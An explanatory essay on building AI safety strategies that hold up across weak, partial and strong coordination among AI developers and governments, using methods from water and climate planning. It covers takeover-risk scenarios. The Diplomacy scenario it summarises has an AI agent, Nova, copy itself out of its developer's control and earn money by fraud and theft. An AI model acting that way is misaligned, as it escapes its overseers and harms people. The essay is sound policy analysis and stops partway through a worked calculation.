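# Building AI safety strategies that adapt to unpredictable levels of coordination

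## What the planning problem is and where the methods come from

An AI safety strategy is a plan for keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies, governments and research institutes all write such plans. Most of the plans depend on a guess about how others will behave, such as whether rival companies will also hold back a dangerous model, whether a government will enforce its rules, or whether a foreign competitor will keep an agreement. The *coordination level* is how far the relevant AI developers and governments jointly restrain themselves and can check on one another. Nobody can forecast it well, and a strategy that suits one level may do harm at another. Water managers and climate planners, who cannot predict sea level fifty years ahead, have developed methods for planning without a reliable forecast. Those methods can help with AI too, although coordination,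 unlike sea level, responds to what the planner does.

### A delay that may or may not pay

Suppose the company with the most capable model in the world has a *lead* of four months over its nearest competitor. Shortly before release, its safety staff find behaviour in the model that they cannot explain, and they ask for six months to study it.

If the competitors also hold back, the company loses little by waiting six months, and the models that eventually reach the public are safer. If they don't, one of them releases a comparable model after four months, with whatever precautions it has taken. By the time the company has repaired its own model, the public has been using the competitor's for two months, and the company has lost customers and some influence over industry standards.

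An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Compared with releasing on schedule, delaying is worth +6 to a company if the others delay too and −4 if they do not. If *p* is the probability that the others delay, the expected value of delaying is 6*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 4, which is positive when *p* is above 0.4. An adviser who estimates *p* at 0.6 will recommend delaying, while one who estimates it at 0.2 will recommend releasing on schedule. Both can defend their estimates, and nobody can settle which is better before the company has to decide.

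### Who has to coordinate

The smallest group that might coordinate is the handful of leading companies within one country. They can talk to each other easily, but any promise they make is voluntary, and a company that stays out can take customers from those that wait. Their government can turn the promise into a rule and send inspectors, but it relies on the companies for most of its knowledge of what their models can do. Internationally, neither the United States nor China can bind the other's developers with its rules, and either government will hesitate to slow its own companies if it expects the other to race ahead. A dangerous model can do damage far from its developer, so a gap in any of these arrangements weakens the rest.

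Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society to the list, and points out that no single actor has authority over all of them. Developers' published policies are strong on release decisions inside one company but weak on almost everything that involves other actors. Free riding helps to explain this. Everybody benefits from a more careful industry, but the burden falls on whoever slows down, so each company does best by letting the others be careful. A company's safety can also depend on its rivals. Mengesha gives the example of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has noted that it may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

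Companies may fail to cooperate even if they all want to. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players pay into a common fund that averts a disaster only if it reaches a certain size. When the players don't know what that size is, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position, since they disagree about where the danger begins and can't see what the others intend to do. The analogy is loose, since laboratory players don't answer to shareholders, but it gives a reason to doubt that goodwill alone will determine how much developers coordinate.

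### Deep uncertainty

A casino does not know how the next roll of the dice will fall, but it knows the odds and can plan on them. The developer in the example lacks even the odds. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, gave the name *deep uncertainty* to situations in which the analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

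- the right model of how the important forces affect one another;
- the probabilities to put into that model;
- the value of the possible outcomes.

The delay decision has all of these problems. The model is uncertain because a delay by the leader could plausibly shame its rivals into delaying too, or tempt them to catch up. The advisers disagree about the probabilities, as their estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 show. The company's investors, its safety staff and a national security official are also unlikely to agree that delaying alone is worth exactly −4.

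The usual way to decide is to make the best forecast available and choose the plan that does best if it comes true. This "predict, then act" approach runs into trouble when the forecast is wrong. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), influenza headed the British government's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, and the country's preparations did not allow for a disease that, like COVID-19, spreads from people without symptoms. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), the field's standard book, uses the example of the Channel Tunnel between England and France. Most of the traffic studies left out budget airlines and the price changes that ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast.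 The ferry operators' response is the part most relevant to AI, because they were competitors reacting to the project itself.

The alternative is to prepare for several futures at once. Lempert and his co-authors replace the question of what the future will bring with the question of which actions today will serve long-term interests across many futures. They look for plans that are *robust*, meaning that they do acceptably well across many futures, though they may be best in none. The company could, for instance, delay by two months instead of six and still release first. Say that this scores +3 if the others join and −1 if they do not. *Regret* is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future:

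| Plan | Regret if the others delay | Regret if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Delay six months | 0 | 4 |
| Delay two months | 3 | 1 |
| Release on schedule | 6 | 0 |

The short delay is never the best choice, but its largest regret is 3, compared with 4 for the long delay and 6 for no delay. The company can make this comparison without agreeing on *p*.

Planning for several futures can use probabilities, but it brings them in later, once the planner knows where each plan fails. Leaving them out entirely faces a serious objection. According to Marchau and his co-editors, some experts in the climate debate argue that if specialists decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. A developer's board would surely do so. The figure of 0.4 in the delay example helps because the board can debate whether *p* is above or below it, which is easier than agreeing on *p*. *Artificial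 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises using forecasts to lay out the scenarios and not optimizing around a single number.

### The vocabulary, by way of a drive to work

Even a robust plan needs a way to change later, and the methods share a small set of terms for this. For example, a woman who drives to work cannot leave home before eight and has to arrive by nine. The drive now takes 40 minutes, and the traffic is getting worse. She could take the train instead, but the station car park has a four-month waiting list.

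A *tipping point* is the condition under which the current plan no longer meets its goal. Hers is a drive of 60 minutes. She will reach it in 20 months if the drive lengthens by one minute a month, and in 10 if it lengthens by two. She does not know which will happen, and she does not need to yet. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) similarly argue that the date of a tipping point for flood defences varies with the scenario, and that the planner needs to know it only roughly.

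She does need something to watch. A *signpost* is something observable that a planner tracks because it shows which future is arriving, and hers is the average driving time each month. A *trigger* is the signpost value at which a planner begins a change of plan agreed in advance. She sets hers at 50 minutes and joins the waiting list when the average reaches it. The trigger has to come before the tipping point because the new plan has a *set-up time*, here the four months of waiting. If traffic adds two minutes a month to the drive, she has five months between the trigger and the tipping point, which is enough. If it adds three, she has a little over three months and will be late for work for a few weeks.

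A *pathway* is a sequence of plans over time, including the points where one plan can change to another. For a commuter, two possible pathways are "drive, then take the train" and "drive, then move closer to the office." Some steps close off later ones, an effect known in these methods as *lock-in*. For example, a commuter who signs a three-year lease on an expensive car may no longer be able to afford the train or the move.

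One difference is that her choice of trigger does not affect the traffic. But if a developer announces that it will end its delay as soon as a rival releases a comparable model, the rival will read the announcement and may change its plans, for better or worse.

### Four methods and what each added

The oldest of the four methods came out of the US Army's attempts to plan up to thirty years ahead. Army planners had extended current trends into a single likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes this approach as reasonable during the Cold War but dangerous after it. In the method it proposes, the planner starts from an existing plan, identifies the assumptions it depends on, and works out which could fail within the planning period. The planner then chooses signposts for monitoring those weak assumptions. The method also distinguishes shaping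 actions, which are meant to make an assumption hold or fail, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. For example, the developer's six-month delay depends on the assumption that rivals will wait. Proposing a joint delay to them would be a shaping action, and preparing a shorter programme of safety work in case they refuse would be a hedging action.

Adaptive policymaking turned this check on existing plans into a way of writing new ones. RAND developed it for three Dutch ministries that had to plan airports without knowing how air travel would grow. The process in RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) separates what the government should do now from what it can leave until it knows more. It attaches triggers to the signposts and sets limits beyond which the government must reconsider the whole policy. Walker, Rahman and Cave published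 the approach in a journal in 2001.

Robust Decision Making, the method in the 2003 book by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, added computer simulation. The analyst runs candidate plans through hundreds to millions of scenarios, searches for those in which a plan fails, and revises the plan. Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied the method to a century of global economic growth and environmental damage, and found that the only robust strategies were those that could change as new information came in.

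In 2013, Haasnoot and her colleagues combined adaptive policymaking with a technique for sequencing actions over time, and tested the result on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Their main addition is a map of pathways that resembles a metro map, with transfer stations where planners can switch from one plan to another. It shows planners which early choices keep later ones open.

Evidence that these methods produce better decisions is thin. Dewar's team acknowledged from the start that proving a planning method works would require running a competing plan alongside it, which hardly anyone can do. They settled for asking whether planners found it useful. By that test, the later methods have done well. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, examined 238 papers closely and found wide use and a shift from theory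 into practice. They also found that pathways become hard to draw when several actors with different values each make their own moves, and they call for methods in which the actors' plans develop in response to one another. This difficulty, which is a complication in planning a dike, is most of the problem in AI coordination.

### What has been tried for AI

Since 2022, writers on online AI safety forums have proposed applying these methods to AI policy. They typically suggest simulating companies, governments and users that each follow their own rules, then testing policies against thousands of the resulting futures. The proposals outline such models but report no results from a finished one. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, restates the case for using the methods in a period of rapid social change. The paper covers the growth of human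 activity since the mid-twentieth century and its effects on the planet, so it supports the general approach but does not apply it to AI.

Mengesha's paper on the coordination gap comes closer. It recommends Robust Decision Making for developers' safety policies and proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to a common set of scenarios. Each could then see, before a crisis, what the others planned to do. Mengesha did not run a model to test the registry.

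The closest thing to a quantitative study is the pilot in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, from August 2026. Mengesha and colleagues asked what a government must be able to do in an AI emergency. They considered four classes of threat: concentration of power, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. For each class, they built eight scenarios by combining three either-or features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then judged whether each capability would help in each scenario, how much, and at what cost to others, and ranked the capabilities under several rules a government might adopt.

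Two capabilities, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32 percent, the highest share. If the broad pattern holds, a government could start building some capabilities before deciding how much risk to accept. But that is far from certain, because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and describes the ranking as tentative. The pilot also treats joint action as something a government may need in a crisis, and does not examine how well a developer's safety plan would work as joint action became more or less likely.

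No known study applies any of the four methods in full to coordination among AI developers and governments, so the worked examples in the following sections are illustrations. Their scores, like those for the six-month delay, are invented, and anyone making real plans would have to replace them.

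## Setting out the coordination levels to plan for

To test a plan against several futures, a planner first has to write those futures down. This was easy for the commuter because only the traffic varied. Coordination on AI can vary in many ways at once, so a list of every combination would be too long to use. The planner needs a handful of futures that are different enough for a plan to succeed in one and fail in another.

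The coordination levels should not include the planner's own choices, because a planner can't test whether a policy helps in a scenario that already includes it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, offers five scenarios for testing policies, and none includes any intervention by the UK government.

Writers on AI strategy have described the possible futures as a ladder, as a set of types and as a grid.

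### A ladder of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks futures by how much political will there is to stop AI systems from taking control away from people, and gives a plan for each level. Greenblatt is the chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

Plan A requires strong cooperation between countries, which would allow about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled approach to very capable systems. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work. Plan C depends on the leading company, which spends its lead of two to nine months on safety and then quickly hands further work to its AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way. In Plan D, the company gives little support, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E covers the case where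 almost nobody is trying, and the useful work is to build political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He would still put most effort into Plans C and D, even though the lower risk under Plan A seems like a reason to work towards it, because the value of safety work depends on how likely a world is as well as how dangerous it is. He also stresses the part that company staff and leaders can play.

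Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research programme designed for a world of strong cooperation would cut the risk of takeover by 4 percentage points in that world, which has a 5 percent chance of arising. Spending the same money on a programme designed for a world where one company acts alone would cut the risk by 2 points in that world, which has a 40 percent chance. The expected reduction in risk is 0.2 points for the first programme and 0.8 points for the second.

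That calculation takes the odds of each world as given. If a political campaign could shift 5 percentage points of probability from a world with a 50 percent risk of takeover to one with a 10 percent risk, it would reduce the overall risk by 2 percentage points, more than either research programme would. So the case for concentrating on C and D depends partly on how hard it is to change what governments do, and people who agree about the risk in each world can still disagree about that.

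The ladder's main strength is that it measures coordination in time. A planner can compare Plan C's two to nine months with the time a safety measure takes to set up, and rule out anything that needs a year to build. But each rung combines a state of the world with a response to it, and testing a plan requires separating the two. A planner can then ask, for instance, what happens to a company that has prepared for ten years of international restraint and gets six months.

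### Four types of response

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, describe four future trajectories based on what governments do about advanced AI.

In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries jointly build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, preferably well before they agree to use them. They may then halt work on the most advanced systems, possibly for decades. In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than human experts in every field) and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. *Light-Touch* leaves the main decisions to private companies. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the work describes this as similar to the situation at the time.

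Under *Threat of Sabotage*, governments keep one another's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to wreck any project that goes further. This requires no signed agreement, but each government must be able to see its rivals' projects and sabotage them in time. The projects would also need security that keeps out terrorists but not foreign spies.

Barnett and Scher rate each trajectory on four dangers:

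| Trajectory | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings show trade-offs between risks that a single figure for takeover risk cannot. If the United States moved from Light-Touch to a national project, the risk of misuse would fall from high to low, because fewer people could get hold of powerful models. The risks of war and of a lasting harmful regime would both rise from medium to high, and the risk of losing control would stay high. A terrorism specialist and a diplomat could therefore disagree about whether the change was progress.

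These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who openly favour the halt. They call every other trajectory reckless, and the halt is the only one they rate no worse than medium on both war and loss of control. Someone who thought alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's goals to match what people want, was fairly easy would rate the national project more favourably. Barnett and Scher also expect reality to mix the trajectories, so a planner can't count on ending up in exactly one.

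### A grid of speed and concentration

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios, each with two endings, ranging from a plateau in AI's abilities to a rapid takeoff. The scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems.

The grid draws on a longer list of 25 factors, which the Centre for Future Generations narrowed to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team threw out sets that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these using comments from 20 outside experts. It decided not to give likelihoods, so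 that readers would take each future seriously.

Planners have to exclude some combinations, but doing so can remove futures they need to consider. The team dropped every case in which the United States and China race each other before AI has automated AI research, reasoning that governments would probably not make AI a security priority without that automation. But governments can also race because they expect a breakthrough. A planner who accepts the exclusion leaves out a future in which progress is gradual and coordination is still weak.

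One of the nine questions is about coordination. The answer is yes only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold.

The think tank's own *Diplomacy* scenario, set out in full in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), shows the trouble with a yes-or-no question. An AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control and makes about $140,000, mostly by fraud and theft. Public alarm follows, and in 2029 a leading company asks the US and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain capability. Neither country's leader will risk falling behind, so they instead agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public and to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Both countries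 continue developing AI internally. Each can check the other's compliance because a public release is hard to hide.

Two countries have signed and development continues, so the answer is still no. But a company planning for this scenario would act very differently from one planning for no deal.

Both endings start from that bargain. In one, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, and dozens of countries sign a treaty with licences, on-site inspections and a capability ceiling that they review every year. In the other, safety research lags and nobody can verify a halt to internal development. In 2031 the American president permits a limited twelve-month trial of a new system, and Beijing does the same within days. Better verification might have prevented that, but the first ending also needed a scientific breakthrough, so coordination does not explain the whole difference.

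The grid also treats the speed of progress separately. Six months of restraint may delay only a small part of the progress needed to reach dangerous systems if progress is gradual, but most of it if AI is improving itself. Speed therefore affects the value of coordination, and a planner should vary it independently of the level of coordination.

### A detailed picture of strong coordination

*AI 2040: Plan A* spends 90 pages on strong coordination, which ladders and grids cover in a line or two. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released it on July 9, 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the plan as slowing superintelligence down so that the world is ready when it comes. Greenblatt co-wrote the paper with five others.

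The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the story has America make only good choices, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would, including by cheating when that benefits it. The assumption about America makes the story a poor guide to what will happen, though it is still a good guide to what a serious agreement would have to contain.

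*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Alexander thinks this is believable because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their purchases and sales of AI chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power. During this period, existing models keep running but nobody trains new ones.

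Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever safety requires it, almost all AI research becomes visible to everyone, AI spreads to many companies and countries, and progress has to remain reversible. Because of the last principle, the countries take the unusual position of preferring larger data centres to better algorithms, since a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm. China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that a country that breaks the deal can expect to lose its hardware. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the countries stop raising its capabilities and spend the following years on alignment. They resume progress towards superintelligence in 2040.

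The scenario also includes shorter sketches of what America might do instead. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, estimated how each option would turn out if the country attempted it from early 2029, and five of the authors gave odds that it would actually happen. Hamamoto reports the figures:

| Plan in *AI 2040* | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
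|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China, spend the lead on safety | about 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation, no sabotage | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

A further option, Plan S, halts frontier AI progress for at least a few years. It has no row because Lifland's comparison gives no estimates for it.

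These plans use the same letters as Greenblatt's ladder, but with different meanings. Plan B was a lead secured by the US government on the ladder, but here it involves attacking another country's AI projects. Lifland's 72 percent for Plan A leaves a 28 percent risk of takeover, four times Greenblatt's 7 percent. Some of the gap must come from differences between the plans, but it is large for two people who worked on the same scenario. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. A planner can reasonably use the ranking but should be wary of the percentages.

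If the sizes of the steps are even roughly right, coordination inside one country is worth having, but most of the benefit comes only when the main foreign rival joins. A company that stops racing and spends some of its lead on safety improves the odds by 15 points, and domestic regulation adds another 5. Going from there to a verified deal with China adds 27.

The odds in the last column are a reason not to plan for that alone. All five authors who gave odds think their recommended plan is unlikely, and the race is the most likely path. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says that even the project's roadmap for alignment research is for a responsible company in a Plan C world.

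### What one scale hides

These futures can't all be ranked from least coordination to most, because in the US National Project coordination is very strong inside each country and absent between them. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Arms Race* scenario, the American president brings the three leading companies into a secret government programme, where they share their discoveries and work in common data centres. Competition among them nearly disappears. China responds by merging its own companies into a consortium, steals American models, and suffers an American cyberattack on its power supply. Calling this level of coordination "medium" would mislead both a company judging whether its domestic rivals will cut corners and a diplomat judging whether Beijing will.

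Four questions separate what the single scale runs together.

**Who takes part?** The participants may be one company, all the leading companies in a country, two governments or most of the world. The most important factor is whether everyone capable of building a dangerous system is included. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. In *AI 2040*, the same two countries start and most others join within the year.

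**What do they restrict?** The bargain in *Diplomacy* covers public release but not internal development, so it doesn't address a model that escapes from its developer before release. Scher and colleagues would limit dangerous research and the scale of training, but let people keep using today's safe applications. *AI 2040* slows algorithmic progress and lets computing power grow. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of computing power heavily instead and accept slower algorithmic progress, and thought this restriction alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many worlds. A company would have to prepare differently for these two versions, even if the participants and inspections were identical.

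Coordination levels differ in how the parties check each other's compliance. A company can publish a promise, let in auditors of its choice, or open its data centres to a rival government. Under Threat of Sabotage, the parties check by spying on each other. *AI 2040* proposes starting with chip records and inspectors, then adding monitoring equipment, which Alexander estimates would take one or two years to set up.

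**How long does coordination last?** Past agreements have varied widely in duration. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before the last of them expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The quality of inspection also limits how long an agreement can safely last. Alexander cites an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. With poorer inspection, a secret project would need less time, and a long agreement could become more dangerous than a short one.

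Advocates of strong coordination also disagree about how long restraint should last. The AI Futures Project wants to use those years to build better AI under supervision and have it help with alignment, partly because it doubts that a complete halt would hold. MIRI's researchers would wait as long as the science requires. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. Soares still sees some value in trying Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut down development. Which side is right depends on how long a treaty can survive and how hard alignment is, both of which are unknown.

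### Weak, partial and strong

With three possible answers to each of the four questions, there would be 81 futures. Most would add little, because the answers tend to go together: governments that won't admit inspectors are unlikely to accept limits on secret research. Three levels are enough for the worked examples:

| | Weak | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Each developer acts alone | The leading developers of one country and their government, or two governments on a narrow issue | The United States, China and all leading developers, with other countries joining |
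| What they restrict | Only what each company's own policy covers | Release of the most capable models until they pass agreed safety tests; internal development continues | Training and research above an agreed level, including inside companies |
| How they check | Company statements and tests that each company chooses | Inspectors at home; abroad, whatever is public or intelligence services can find | Shared records of AI chips and inspection of one another's data centres |
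| How long it lasts | Months, until a rival catches up or a company changes its mind | One to three years | About ten years, or until developers meet agreed safety conditions |

The durations follow Greenblatt's ranking of plans, in which Plan A corresponds to strong coordination, Plan B to partial coordination, and Plans C, D and E to weak coordination. Plan C counts as weak even though a company spends its whole lead on safety, because the levels describe what developers and governments do jointly and that company is acting alone.

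If the answers point to different levels, the lowest one applies. A ban on dangerous training does little if nobody can check compliance, and excellent inspectors can't make up for a ban that covers only public release. By this rule, Light-Touch is weak, the bargain in *Diplomacy* is partial, and the treaty by Scher and colleagues would be strong if countries carried it out. A US national project is partial if the government uses its lead to test and repair its systems before relying on them, but weak if it uses the lead to race, however firmly it controls the companies.

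Threat of Sabotage does not fit well into the three levels. Like a strong agreement, it could hold back even secret development for years, but it would do so through fear of attack and with a high risk of war. A planner who takes it seriously should test it as a fourth future, because a safety plan that relies on foreign inspectors, or on a few large data centres that a rival could destroy, might do well at all three levels but fail under the threat of sabotage.

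## Testing candidate plans against every level

Once weak, partial and strong coordination have been described, a developer can test plans against each level using Robust Decision Making, a method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in 2003.

### The steps

The people with a stake in the decision start by drawing up four lists together: their goals and how to measure them, the actions open to them, the uncertainties they can't control, and the models that connect actions to results. For an AI developer, a goal might be to avoid losing control of a deployed system, an action might be to fund joint inspections, and an uncertainty might be whether rivals will hold back a dangerous AI model. The models in the fourth list can be computer simulations or just tables of expert judgements.

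The analysts then run each plan through every future and record how it does. The record is usually too long to learn much from directly, so they next use *scenario discovery*, a search for the simplest description of the futures in which a plan fails. An algorithm normally does this search, but a person can do it by hand in a small invented case.

Suppose a developer is considering an *agreement plan*, which stakes most of its effort on joint restraint. Its planners test the plan in twelve futures, which combine the three coordination levels with fast or gradual AI progress and with inspectors who can or can't detect secret training. The plan fails in all four futures with weak coordination. It also fails in one future with partial coordination, where progress is fast and inspectors can't detect secret training. "Coordination is weak" is a good short description of these failures. Its *coverage*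 is 80 percent, because it includes four of the five failures, and its *density* is 100 percent, because the plan fails in every future that fits it. The planners could add a clause to include the fifth failure, but the description would be longer and harder to use.

Once they know when the plan fails, they can revise it. Here they might move some staff and money from diplomacy to the company's own safety work, so that it has something to fall back on if talks collapse. The revised plan will do worse in futures where an agreement would have worked, so they compare it with the old one to see what they would lose under each. They then repeat the test, looking for futures they missed.

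*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical examination of the method, describes an early use of it by David Robalino and Robert Lempert. They compared carbon taxes alone with a combination of taxes and subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 futures. The combination did better if serious climate damage and certain market failures were both at least moderately likely. Robalino and Lempert had studied only a few of the model's uncertainties closely, so they then had a computer search the rest for a future that would overturn their result, and it found none.

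Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that much of the value of methods like this comes from helping people structure a decision before they make it. For example, planners for the reservoirs that supply Boston want at least a 95 percent chance of meeting the city's demand in any given year. They work backwards from that figure to the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the present reservoirs would miss it. This sorts every possible climate into "too dry" or "wet enough", so climate scientists only have to judge the chances of those two. The drawback is that "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a severe one. An AI developer could similarly ask forecasters whether coordination will be strong enough for its plan to work, which is easier than estimating the odds of every possible treaty.

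### What testing changed on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest. In 2010 seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the river's largest dams, began studying whether the river could meet demand up to 2060. They combined many possible river flows with six projections of demand and two ways of running the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures. A computer model simulated the reservoirs month by month in each one.

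Under existing management, the system failed in many of them. Scenario discovery described the failures in the lower part of the basin with two conditions. Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, was in danger of dropping below an elevation of 1,000 feet if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The historical record already included such conditions.

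The team then tested four packages of measures. The model added the measures in each package one at a time as reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set values. No package performed best on every criterion. In the futures with declining flow, the two that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that favoured environmental measures protected the lake less well but cost less, between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion.

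Some measures did well in almost any future. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) lists urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination among them, and suggests considering ocean desalination in futures that need more investment. The states and the Bureau went on to develop the low-regret measures. Follow-up work at RAND found that if the chance of a severe decline in the river's flow was around 30 percent or more, everything the study had considered would probably be too little, and the basin would need more drastic changes, such as water markets or new pricing.

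The Bureau used the method again when its operating rules for Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the next large reservoir upstream, were about to expire. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes testing each option in 1,200 futures, which combine 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels. The Bureau scored each option by the share of futures in which it met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. It found that one option was likely to miss that goal if the flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. The lowest ten-year average on record, from 2012 to 2021, was 11.8 million. People who disagree about the climate forecast can still conclude that the option will probably fail unless the river carries more water than it has recently.

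The river's managers also faced a coordination problem because the states disagreed about who should give up water. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) therefore includes an option called Basic Coordination, which the Bureau could put into effect in 2027 if the water users reached no new agreement. The report names no preferred option because none had consensus.

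Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says that the method's mix of discussion and analysis promotes consensus. It had not produced consensus on the Colorado by the summer of 2026. Cohen (2026), in *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*, reported that the government released its final environmental study in July after years of stalled negotiations. According to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), the government adopted a ten-year framework in August but set detailed operating rules for only two years, partly so that it could respond if the states reached an agreement. Both reservoirs had just reached record lows. People can understand exactly where a plan fails and still refuse to make the sacrifices needed to fix it. AI developers should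 expect the same and have their own version of Basic Coordination ready.

### Three plans and four ways to choose

A small invented example shows how the choice itself works. A developer is comparing the agreement plan with a *go-alone plan*, which relies on its own safety work, and a *mixed plan*, which divides effort between the two. The planners give each plan a score out of 100 for how well it protects people from serious harm:

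| Plan | Weak | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-alone | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Agreement | 40 | 70 | 95 |
| Mixed | 55 | 72 | 85 |

The go-alone plan doesn't need anyone's help, so its score varies by only 10 points. The agreement plan is excellent if others join and poor if they don't. Each plan is best at one level, so the planners need a rule for choosing.

A planner who uses *maximin*, a form of worst-case reasoning, chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 60 for go-alone, 40 for agreement and 55 for mixed, so this planner chooses go-alone.

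A plan's regret at a given level of coordination is how far it scores below the best plan for that level. At the weak level, the best plan scores 60 and the agreement plan scores 40, so the agreement plan's regret is 20. *Minimax regret* means choosing the plan whose largest regret across all levels is smallest.

| Plan | Regret at weak | Regret at partial | Regret at strong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
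| Go-alone | 0 | 7 | 25 | 25 |
| Agreement | 20 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Mixed | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

This rule favours the mixed plan, which is never far behind the best one.

*Satisficing* means setting a score that counts as good enough and looking for plans that reach it. Robust satisficing means choosing the plan that reaches it in as many futures as possible. If the planners set that score at 50, both the go-alone plan and the mixed plan pass at every level of coordination, but if they set it at 60, only the go-alone plan does.

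The last rule is to maximize *expected value*, the average score weighted by the probability of each future. To keep the algebra short, leave out the partial level for now and let *p* be the probability of strong coordination. The expected scores are:

- go-alone: 60(1 − *p*) + 70*p* = 60 + 10*p*
- agreement: 40(1 − *p*) + 95*p* = 40 + 55*p*
- mixed: 55(1 − *p*) + 85*p* = 55 + 30*p*

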